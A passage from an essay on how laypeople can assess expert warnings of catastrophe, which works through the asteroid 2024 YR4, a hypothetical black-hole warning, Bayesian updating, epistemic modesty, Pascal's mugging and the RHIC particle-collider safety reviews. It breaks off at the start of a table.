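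Other researchers could check part of the work too. In February 2025, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put the chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon at 1.7%, which later rose to 4.3%. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) took the asteroid's orbit and its margins of error from NASA's public database, simulated 10,000 copies of the asteroid that fitted the measurements, and followed each one to 2032. About 4.1% of the copies hit the Moon, give or take 0.2 percentage points. This is a good check on the last step of NASA's calculation, but not on the orbit itself.

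People can also test a predicted impact years in advance, because an orbit that puts the asteroid in a certain place in 2032 must have put it in particular places in earlier years. *2024 YR4* (2026), a study of telescope images from 2016, explains that astronomers searched old images for the asteroid because finding it could confirm or rule out an impact without years of waiting.

Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 then tested the earlier estimate of the asteroid's path. Before them, one of the coordinates describing its path past Earth was −269,000 kilometers, with a margin of 23,000. Afterwards it was −280,610 kilometers, with a margin of 720, according to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026). The new value was well inside the old margin, as it usually should be if the margins are calculated correctly. The asteroid will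 miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometers, and the new orbit also rules out any impact with Earth for the next 100 years. In March, NASA lowered the chance of a Moon impact from 4.3% to zero, according to the Associated Press article *No chance asteroid will slam into the moon in 2032, NASA says* (2026).

According to ESA, an asteroid of this size hits Earth every few thousand years on average, so nobody needed to argue about whether an impact was possible. Sunlight pushes on an asteroid and gradually changes its path, which a critic could have raised as an objection. But in the Webb study, the push from the asteroid's own uneven heating increased the uncertainty in the orbit by only about 5%, and the direct pressure of sunlight mattered even less. The astronomers recalculated the probability as observations came in, so it was clear what would change their minds. Asteroid astronomers had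 also already set 1% as the level for a formal warning, so they couldn't choose the threshold to suit their feelings about this asteroid.

The field also has a track record. Astronomers discovered the asteroid Apophis in 2004 and gave it a slight chance of hitting Earth in 2029 or 2036. Observations in 2013 ruled that out, according to ScienceAlert's *It's Official* (2026).

*Second-Order Assessment of Scientific Expert Claims and Sharing Epistemic Burdens* argues that experts should make it easier for laypeople to assess them. The asteroid astronomers did this well. They published their probabilities and revised them when the evidence changed, and a reporter could compare one agency's figure with another's.

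### What the black-hole astronomers would have to show

The black-hole astronomers gave the schoolteacher an estimate of 30%, ten times the asteroid's peak of 3%. The asteroid estimate came from measured errors in a known kind of orbit, while the black-hole estimate includes a judgement, not based on any measurement, about whether a black hole can destroy the universe. The astronomers would have to answer the six questions for each part of their claim.

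The easiest thing for the specialists to show is that the black hole exists. They could publish their telescope data and have another group look for the object. To show that it behaves as they say, they could predict how its gravity will bend the light of certain stars over the next two years, with dates and margins of error, and let other astronomers check. These predictions should differ from those for an ordinary black hole, because otherwise their success would show only that a black hole is there.

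Good results on these two parts would still leave the schoolteacher far from 30%. If she became 95% sure of the black hole's behavior as well as its existence, her estimate would rise from about 1 in 5,300 to about 1 in 1,100. To go much higher, she needs a reason to raise the 1 in 1,000 chance she gave that the effects would reach everywhere.

The astronomers need cosmologists who took no part in the paper to work out independently whether the effects could spread everywhere. They also need to explain why this hasn't happened already. Physicists defending particle colliders answer a similar question by pointing out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without disaster. If this kind of black hole is rare but not unique, the universe has probably contained others. The universe's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though, because nobody could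 have observed its destruction. The astronomers should also name a result that would make them withdraw the warning, such as a proof that the effects die out within one galaxy. If they say no result would, the schoolteacher should trust their 30% much less.

### Whether using the checks takes expertise

Levy agrees that criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's point to real signs of reliability, but argues that a novice can't use them to settle a dispute between experts, because using them well also takes expertise. For example, all scientists depend heavily on one another, and telling sensible reliance from herding takes inside knowledge of the field. Similarly, a driver can tell that his new brakes work, but not whether the mechanic was right to replace the old ones. An outsider would have the same problem with any warning of catastrophe that people acted on, since nobody would see what would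 have happened otherwise.

Levy compares this to epistemic trespassing. If a good physicist is unreliable when she judges a dispute in biology, a schoolteacher who judges it by looking up credentials is unlikely to do better. He thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to its professors. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will trust the wrong experts, even if he checks their credentials just as carefully. Levy therefore wants philosophers to give up on the novice's problem and societies to make the signs of trustworthiness more reliable.

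He is right about a good deal of this. The schoolteacher didn't check anyone's asteroid calculations. She took ESA's word that the estimates were independent, so she was extending her trust in space agencies. He also says that if a criterion could settle a dispute, people would usually have used it already. That is plausible for climate change, which people have argued about for decades, but less so for a black-hole warning first reported this morning.

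Levy's argument is also about choosing which experts to believe, while the schoolteacher only wants a better probability. It helps her that failing a check is often easier to see than passing it. Anyone can find out that the astronomers have published no calculation or refuse to share their data, but it takes a physicist to say whether a published calculation is correct. So an outsider can use the checks to dismiss a bad warning more confidently than to accept a good one, and a warning that passes all six could still be wrong. If a warning fails, she has lost a reason to believe in the danger but hasn't gained much reason to think she is safe.

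### Replacing one's own reasons or taking advice

Suppose the schoolteacher has done all this and decided that the astronomers know much more than she does. Philosophers disagree about what she should then do with her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski thinks that an authority's word should replace her own reasons. According to Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still knows that she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the law.

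The main argument for this view comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. If someone else is right more often than I am, I will do worse by overruling him than by accepting what he says. Zagzebski cites an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always guess green and are right 75% of the time. People guess green only 75% of the time, so they are right in about 63% of cases (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

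Lackey replies that people could do as well as the rats by giving the authority's word enough weight, without ignoring everything else. The odds arithmetic supports Lackey's reply. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and the schoolteacher, judging independently, is right 60% of the time. The expert's opinion then has a Bayes factor of 9 and the schoolteacher's has a factor of 1.5. If both answers were equally likely to begin with and the two disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 in the expert's favor, so the schoolteacher should side with the expert every time. But she should be 86% confident when they disagree and 93% confident when they agree. If she ignored her own opinion, she would lose that information and be 90% confident in both cases.

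Zagzebski's view has more trouble when authorities conflict. If the astronomers and the physicists are both authorities, each group's word is supposed to replace the schoolteacher's other reasons. The schoolteacher can't accept both contradictory claims. She could refuse to believe either, but this would be a mistake if one group had much better support. To find out, she would have to weigh the evidence for each side, which she is supposed to stop doing once an authority has spoken. Zagzebski could reply that the schoolteacher should first decide which group is the real authority and only then defer to it. That is consistent, but making that decision is then the difficult part, and her view doesn't include a way to do it.

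Lackey thinks of experts as advisers. Jurors often hear one expert for the prosecution and another for the defense, and nobody tells them that either expert's word replaces the rest of the evidence. On this view, if two equally reliable and independent experts disagree, with factors of 9 and one ninth, the factors cancel out and the schoolteacher is back where she started. She can then use whatever else she knows, including the results of the six checks.

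Lackey is too hopeful about how easily people can identify good advisers. She says novices can tell who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind, even if they can't tell who is right. This is true, but a charming fraud can do all of these things.

Lackey makes another, more useful point with the example of a cancer specialist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, knowing only that a competent colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but she can't answer his questions about it, and Lackey argues that an expert who makes such a statement should be able to. The schoolteacher can test both sides this way by asking a follow-up question. If an astronomer can't explain why the effects would spread beyond one galaxy, or a physicist can't explain why they wouldn't, that person is probably repeating what someone else said.

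## Combining the evidence into a probability and a decision

After questioning both camps, the schoolteacher needs to form one estimate of the danger and decide what to do. Suppose that before hearing anyone's opinion, she gave the astronomers' whole claim a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. She will have to defend that figure, but it is good enough to show the arithmetic.

The schoolteacher should count each camp as one opinion, because its members' opinions are not independent. The astronomers' alarm multiplies the odds of danger by about 1.25 if their field is self-selected, and the physicists' lack of concern multiplies them by about 0.96 if only one physicist in twenty has examined the question. The combined factor of 1.2 raises her estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,300. Even if the astronomers took up the subject before anyone thought it dangerous, and half the physicists have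 examined it, her estimate rises only to about 1 in 3,800, because the factors are then 4.75 and 0.55.

An independent recalculation is much stronger evidence. Suppose physicists with no stake in the answer redo the whole argument. If the claim is true, they reach the astronomers' result 90% of the time and miss it 10% of the time through their own mistakes. If it is false, they still reach that result 2% of the time by repeating an error. A successful recalculation then has a Bayes factor of 90 divided by 2, or 45, which raises the schoolteacher's probability from 1 in 8,300 to about 1 in 190. A failed one has a factor of 10 divided by 98, or about 0.1, which lowers it from 1 in 8,300 to about 1 in 82,000.

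Even a warning that passes the test is probably false, for the same reason that half of Anna's rain forecasts were false alarms. Out of 10,000 warnings like this one, only one would be true, but about 200 false ones would pass.

A second successful recalculation would raise the schoolteacher's estimate from 1 in 190 to almost 1 in 5 if the two teams' mistakes were unrelated. But if half of each team's 2% chance of confirming a false claim comes from a mistake in the physics that both teams accept, both would confirm a false claim about 1% of the time. The second success would then raise her estimate only to about 1 in 105. She should therefore prefer a second team that uses a different method.

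### Choosing the starting figure

The evidence multiplies the odds by the same amount wherever the schoolteacher begins, so her starting figure matters a great deal.

| Starting figure | After hearing both camps | If a recalculation succeeds | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 84 | 35% | 1 in 810 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 82,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 420,000 | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 4 million |
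| 1 in a billion | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 19 million | 1 in 8 billion |

The third row is the 2 in a million that she got earlier by multiplying her chances for the three parts of the claim.

The record of earlier predictions of doom could also provide a starting figure. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists many of them. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly by bombing from the air. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 17th century, but civilization survived. In later predictions, the cause was nuclear explosions, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of metals and fuels, pollution, or a planet too hot to live on.

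All eight predictions of apocalypse failed. Under a rule from the mathematician Laplace, after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1 in n + 2, if every success rate seemed equally likely at the start. Eight failures give 1 in 10. The schoolteacher would need 9,998 failures to reach her figure of 1 in 10,000, so eight justify it only if she already thought such predictions were nearly always wrong.

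The list also isn't a clear record of false alarms. The three nuclear predictions are about the effects of a large nuclear war, which has never happened. A warning can look like a false alarm afterwards because people acted on it. Pollution did not ruin the world partly because, as Palladium itself says, most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 health and environmental scares that various writers had called false alarms. About a third of the dangers were real, including acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. They found only four cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. But they left out alarms that regulators never acted on, such as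 the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. Four in 88 is therefore too low for the schoolteacher, who wants to know how often warnings are wrong, whether or not regulators act on them.

The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to report a correct prediction of extinction. The blogger Cold Button Issues concludes in *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* that we can learn little from a history of failed prophecies.

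This is a version of an argument about natural disasters. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets it out with a simple model that uses two probabilities, that a catastrophe happens and that humanity survives it. If these are 1 in 2 and 1 in 10, then out of 100 worlds, 50 avoid the catastrophe and 5 survive it. Only 5 of the 55 surviving worlds, or 1 in 11, have a catastrophe in their past, so survivors who estimated the danger from their own history would put it 5.5 times too low. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concluded that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes of this kind happen.

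Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this leaves out half the evidence. Survivors do tend to see fewer catastrophes in their history than the true rate would predict, but their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. Suppose a world survives only 1 catastrophe in 10. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 2 per generation, the world would have a 55% chance of surviving one generation and almost no chance of surviving a hundred. If the chance were 1 in 11, it would survive a hundred generations about once in 5,000 tries. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true rate. He compares the problem to estimating a coin's bias while a dog watches and sometimes barks at heads. If the dog stays quiet, the count of heads is still the best evidence about the coin.

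Thomas seems more persuasive to me here, though he admits that his answer depends on disputed views about how people should reason from their own existence. The disagreement matters less for the schoolteacher than one would expect, because most of the predictions on the list were about famine or the collapse of civilization, which plenty of people would have survived to report.

She can also use the date Earth formed as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, agreed that survival alone proves little, and looked for evidence that isn't biased by the fact that we survived. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is rather late. If something regularly destroyed whole regions of space, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, that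 such events happen at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas, who treats our survival as direct evidence, gets 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, Tegmark and Bostrom's limit is about one event per billion years, or a chance of at most 1 in 10 million per century.

If the astronomers expect the end within a century, a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 looks a thousand times too high. Starting at 1 in 10 million, the schoolteacher would reach only about 1 in 185,000 after a successful recalculation. But the lower starting probability also rests on an argument, which could be wrong or might not cover this kind of black hole.

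### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. Suppose that a report concludes that a catastrophe has a chance of one in a billion. The report has really given the chance of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Let X stand for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, and never both, so we can add the two chances:

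P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance of two things together is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. That turns the sum into

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues suppose, for example, that an argument that looks very solid has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has one chance in 1,000 of happening. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report's argument is flawed. The total would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion, or even zero.

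Ord and colleagues collected several kinds of evidence on how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, although lives depend on it. A sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal had mistakes in about 11% of their statistical results.

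A correct calculation can also rest on a bad model. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the theory behind the model is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats its interior. Ord and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the reliability of the theory, the model and the calculation separately. If each has one chance in 1,000 of failing, the whole argument has about three chances in 1,000 of failing.

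These error rates are rough, and they probably overstate the chance of a mistake that matters. A rounding error in a medical paper rarely reverses its conclusion, and a physicist can exaggerate a safety margin even when there is no danger. On the other hand, journals don't retract every paper with a serious flaw. For an important argument that several groups have checked, a one in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake seems reasonable to me, while one in a billion seems too low.

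P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, is harder to estimate. A bad argument for safety isn't evidence of danger, so if the argument fails, the schoolteacher should return to the probability she would have given if nobody had made it. For the black hole, suppose she gives one chance in 100 that the limit from the age of the Earth is wrong or doesn't apply, and one chance in 100 that the astronomers' claim is true in that case. The second term is then 1 in 10,000, and the 1 in 10 million from the first term hardly adds to it. This is a weak defence of her starting figure, because with one chance in 1,000 for each number she would get about 1 in 900,000. Any figure between these two seems defensible, and she should check whether her decision would be the same at both.

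The formula does not justify alarm about everything, although even the argument that dropping a pencil is safe can't be perfectly certain. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel. I would add that P(X | not A) is tiny for a pencil. If it is one in a trillion, a flawed safety argument matters very little.

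But an alarmist can always set P(X | not A) to one in 1,000 instead, because the formula doesn't restrict that choice. It proves that one in a billion is too confident without showing that one in a million is right. Justifying a larger value for P(X | not A) requires a definite mechanism that people who understand the subject can't easily rule out.

The formula also allows confidence in small probabilities. People run lotteries successfully, as Ord and colleagues point out, and a lottery's organizers know exactly how the draw works. For a catastrophe, a second safety argument that relies on different physics helps a great deal. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that it is real, and that each criticize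 the other's work.

Their reasoning applies to their own paper, as they acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The combined estimate is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The same doubt reduces a very high estimate. If the schoolteacher thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the astronomers' argument is sound, their 30% estimate adds only 0.3 percentage points to her total.

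### Whether to adopt the balance of expert opinion

The schoolteacher relies on her own judgement at several points in this arithmetic, and perhaps she should trust it less. Gregory Lewis, who has researched biological catastrophes, defends an extreme version of this view in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that a person should give her own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally capable person, and that on most questions she should believe what an idealized consensus of experts believes.

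Lewis argues mainly from symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard each other's reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. A bystander who knew only this would have no reason to favour either and would say 60%. Adam knows everything the bystander knows, so he should say 60% too. If he gave his own reasons extra weight, he would be counting them twice, because they are already part of his 80%. When the other person is an expert, Lewis compares the amateur's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, because someone who can see the clock learns nothing more from the sundial.

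Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, argued the other side in a book published the same month. According to MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017), the book opens by comparing modesty with the alternative of asking how a society can come to neglect obvious improvements. Yudkowsky thinks that where experts have poor incentives, an outsider can sometimes see that they are wrong.

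Yudkowsky also thinks that being modest means ignoring evidence. Someone who has studied a subject and practised avoiding certain mistakes shouldn't judge herself by the average reliability of everyone who believes they reason well. He gives the example of dreamers, who usually think they are awake. If about a third of the moments in which people believe they are awake occur in dreams, a reader of this sentence who followed the modest rule would put the chance that she is asleep at a third. He also asked a defender of modesty why he didn't share most people's belief in God. The man answered "just no", relying on his own judgement rather than the majority's.

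Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He once spent two months writing a lesson on ignoring money already spent, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised improvising one and seeing what happened. The lesson failed, and since then he has hesitated to disagree with her when she has heard his reasons. But he rejects moving towards other people's opinions by default. Alignment Forum's *Modest Epistemology* contrasts him with the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that even irrational people benefit from moving their opinions towards each other.

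Lewis points out to people who hope to beat the experts that although many experts have been wrong, many more mavericks have been. Even the best contrarians he knows of are right more often than chance, but not most of the time. I think this is reason enough for an outsider who can't follow the physics not to trust her own opinion about black holes.

Strong modesty doesn't settle which experts to follow. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives would soon become thousands of times more powerful. Specialists in explosives would have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He suggests finding out whether either group had persuaded the other, or what a third party with access to both had decided. The American and German governments, for instance, had sided with the physicists. His suggestion is sensible, but it requires the sort of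 judgement that modesty was supposed to replace, and Lewis concedes that strong modesty works less well in such cases.

In the black hole case, if the schoolteacher averaged the astronomers' 30% with a physicist's one in a million, she would get 15%. That is far too high if the astronomers selected themselves, and far too low if they are right and the physicist never looked into it. Lewis instead corrects for selection and for people who copy each other, and so puts the chance that God exists at 10% despite the views of philosophers of religion. He gives cold fusion 1 in 100,000, where Price thought the chance was above 5%. The same corrections produced the factors of 1.25 and 0.96, so in practice his method is similar to the schoolteacher's.

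Modesty can also make people's stated opinions less useful as evidence for everyone else. Suppose Adam says 80%, and Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% out of respect for him. Charlie, who privately thinks 40%, then averages their stated opinions with his own. He gets 60% instead of 53%, the average of the three original opinions, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. The more each person defers to the average so far, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight.

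Lewis's remedy is for people to keep two numbers, one for how the evidence looks to them and one for what they believe after taking other people's opinions into account. A physicist asked about the black hole should report the number based on how the evidence looks to them, while the schoolteacher, who is trying to combine other people's judgements, needs the number that takes those judgements into account.

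### Checks, cheap precautions and costly prevention

Lewis thinks a contrarian with a decent record should keep believing the consensus but may have good reason to investigate further. Similarly, the schoolteacher can think the black hole is almost certainly harmless and still want somebody to pay for a recalculation.

As with the couple's marquee, an action is worth its cost if the probability of the danger, times the chance that the action prevents the loss, times the size of the loss, exceeds the cost. No precaution would be worth anything if nothing could stop the black hole, so suppose that a huge spacecraft would have a 10% chance of diverting it. Suppose also that society will spend up to £1 million to save a life, which makes eight billion lives worth £8,000 trillion.

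The spacecraft is the costly form of prevention. If it costs £10 trillion, it is worth building when the probability of danger is above 1 in 80. At 1 in 8,300, its expected benefit is about £0.1 trillion. One successful recalculation raises the probability to 1 in 190 and the expected benefit to about £4 trillion, which is still less than the cost. If a second team also succeeds, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first team's, the probability rises to almost 1 in 5 and the expected benefit to over £150 trillion, so society should build the spacecraft. If the teams might share a mistake and the probability is only 1 in 105, society should wait for a third check.

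Waiting can be reasonable even when the universe is at stake, because £10 trillion could save ten million people from other dangers at £1 million a life. False alarms can also kill people more directly. Hansen and Tickner note that the American response to swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths and took resources away from other health problems.

A cheaper precaution is worth taking at a lower probability. Suppose that designing the spacecraft now would cost £1 billion and raise its chance of success by one percentage point if society ever had to build it in a hurry. Suppose also, for simplicity, that society would build it in time whenever the danger was real. The design work is worth paying for if the probability of the danger is above 1 in 80,000. At the schoolteacher's 1 in 8,300, the expected benefit is nearly £10 billion, so she should support the work. If a failed recalculation lowers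 the probability to 1 in 82,000, the expected benefit falls just below the cost, and the work can stop.

A check can prevent a catastrophe only by changing what people do next. Three physicists working for a month might cost £30,000. Suppose that society pays for two such checks, by teams whose mistakes are unrelated, and builds the spacecraft only if both teams confirm the danger. The chance that the danger is real and both teams confirm it is about 1 in 10,000. Multiplied by the 10% chance that the spacecraft works and the £8,000 trillion at stake, this is worth about £78 billion. There is also about a 4 in 10,000 chance that society would build the spacecraft needlessly. The expected cost of building it, including when it is needed, is about £5 billion. The two checks are therefore worth roughly £73 billion and cost £60,000. They would still be worth more than they cost if the £73 billion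 estimate were a million times too high.

The decision is different when people would cause the danger themselves, because they can prevent it by not going ahead. Ord and colleagues consider a particle collider that might destroy the Earth and its 6.5 billion people. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster has to stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be confident that it was that low without further argument. Their limit ignores the experiment's benefits, and someone who expected the experiment to save lives eventually would accept more risk.

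Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that nobody should stake everything on one bet, even a very good one, because a loss would leave nothing to recover with. He accepts that this can't be an absolute rule, since every new technology has some tiny chance of ending the world, as the first vaccination did.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Expected-loss arithmetic has the well-known weakness that, if the loss is large enough, any probability above zero seems to justify any cost. Anyone with a frightening story could then use it to demand the world's savings. The sums so far gave moderate answers because they counted only people alive today. At a probability of one in a billion, they make the spacecraft worth only £800,000. If the schoolteacher also counts a billion billion people who might live in the future, the same probability makes it worth £100 trillion,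 ten times its cost.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned this into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal gives him one chance in 10 quadrillion of having such powers and keeping his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal's expected return is 100 happy days for the one he gives up. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* has the mugger ask only for a pint of beer and rely on plausible claims about humanity's long future instead of magic.

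Pascal partly answered this earlier in the dialogue, when he gave the mugger one chance in 1,000 of paying back ten times the money but a much smaller chance of paying back 2,000 times as much. Robin Hanson proposed a general rule that a claim becomes less probable as the promised payoff grows. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty could make people dismiss claims that are probable enough to act on. His objection seems right, because an asteroid that threatens a billion people is not a thousand times less likely to exist than one that threatens a million merely because more people are in its way. The penalty makes more sense for a claim supported only by somebody's word, since a liar can promise a larger number just as easily.

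Another answer is that the opposite outcome may be just as likely. Some other stranger might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, just as holding on to a pencil might be as dangerous as dropping it. This answer works when there is no evidence at all, but it fails once there is a little evidence on one side, because a small difference between two tiny probabilities, multiplied by an enormous loss, is still enormous. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of what his choices are worth, and the two consider how far this would protect him in future.

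One could also ignore every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a billion. Most people do something like this, but which risks they ignore then depends on how they divide them up. A thousand dangers with a probability of one in two billion each would all fall below the cutoff, although together they amount to one in two million.

None of these replies fully solves the problem, and I know of none that does, but the schoolteacher may not need a full solution. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that working to reduce the risk of human extinction is no more a mugging than voting in an election, which people consider reasonable although a single vote very rarely decides the result. At 1 in 8,300 or 1 in 190, the black hole is far more probable than the mugger's magic. The case for the checks doesn't depend on counting future generations either, because £60,000 is a small price even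 if we count only the people alive now.

If her estimate were one in a quadrillion, and the spacecraft looked worthwhile only when she counted billions of imagined future people, she should refuse to build it. People could use thousands of other stories to justify the same kind of request, and she would have no evidence for choosing between them. She could still ask the person telling the story for a calculation that others can check.

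## Particle colliders: checking physicists' assurances of safety

The dispute over particle colliders reverses the thought experiment. Nearly all the specialists, who are the physicists who plan, run and study high-energy collisions, have been calm, while a few other scientists and some members of the public have been alarmed. An outsider therefore has to judge an assurance instead of a warning. The selection effect changes direction too, because someone who thinks a collider might destroy the Earth is unlikely to spend a career building one.

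A physicist can answer a single warning by refuting one of its steps, but to assure people that a machine is safe, she has to rule out every danger, including any that nobody has thought of.

### The gold collider on Long Island

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which smashes gold nuclei together. That July, Scientific American printed a letter from a reader who asked whether the collider might make black holes. In the same issue the physicist Frank Wilczek compared another hypothetical product, the strangelet, to a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. The Sunday Times followed with an article headlined "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), the article wasn't inflammatory and mentioned nothing that hadn't already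 appeared in Scientific American or a physics journal.

The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the dangers. Their 1999 report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which they later revised, considered a black hole, a collapse of empty space into a different state, and a strangelet. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain many of a third kind, the strange quark. Nobody has ever found a strangelet. If any exist and have a negative charge, one might attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, and keep growing until it consumed the planet. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons as an ordinary nucleus does.

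Strange matter could cause a disaster at RHIC only if it were stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to do harm, those lumps were negatively charged, and RHIC made one. The reviewers thought each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and collisions are very hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Using data from an older accelerator, the reviewers estimated that making one typical dangerous strangelet would take about 10^46 collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 in ten years.

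An outsider can't check that estimate. But the physicists also had an argument from nature, which is easier to follow.

### The cosmic ray argument and its gap

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. The Moon has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to stop them. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on the Moon about 10^28 times, at energies at least as high as those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. The Moon has survived about 50,000 trillion times as many collisions as were planned for RHIC.

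However, the Moon's collisions differ from RHIC's in an important way, as *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) explains. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, whatever the collision makes keeps flying forward at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop. At RHIC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so their motions cancel and a strangelet might be left almost at rest. Cosmic rays could therefore have made many dangerous strangelets on the Moon that all broke up before doing any harm.

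Dar and colleagues therefore looked for natural collisions that were more like RHIC's. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until a newly forming star swept it up, and would later turn the star into strange matter, causing an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovas per galaxy every thousand years. From this, Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of a disaster over ten years at RHIC was at most 1 in 50 million.

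This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted a millionth of a second could start growing at RHIC, but one made in space would decay long before a star could form around it. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that observation alone gives no completely satisfactory limit if one makes the worst assumption at every point. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) examined such gaps and noted that they do not affect the theoretical arguments.

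Still, the two arguments are stronger together. The Moon's survival is evidence against short-lived strangelets, and the number of supernovae is evidence against strangelets that emerge only at rest. Neither argument would apply to a dangerous strangelet that was both short-lived and made only at rest. The physicists also deserve credit for publishing the gaps themselves. Dar and his co-authors worked at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that was planning similar experiments.

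The cosmic ray argument is much stronger when applied to the collapse of empty space. Such a collapse would spread at the speed of light, so it doesn't matter whether the debris of the collision is moving. About 10^47 comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now, which limits the chance at RHIC to about 2 in 10^36. This limit counts our survival as evidence that collapses are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom didn't, because observers can only exist where no collapse has reached them. Using their limit from the age of the Earth would weaken the figure by a factor of about ten, too little to matter.

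### What the physicists called a comfortable margin

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, was more interested in what physicists had said about the limits than in whether the limits were correct. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he compared the first and second versions of the Brookhaven report. The limits depended on which lunar collisions the reviewers counted.

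| Collisions counted on the Moon | Highest chance of disaster, first version | Revised version |
| --- | --- | --- |
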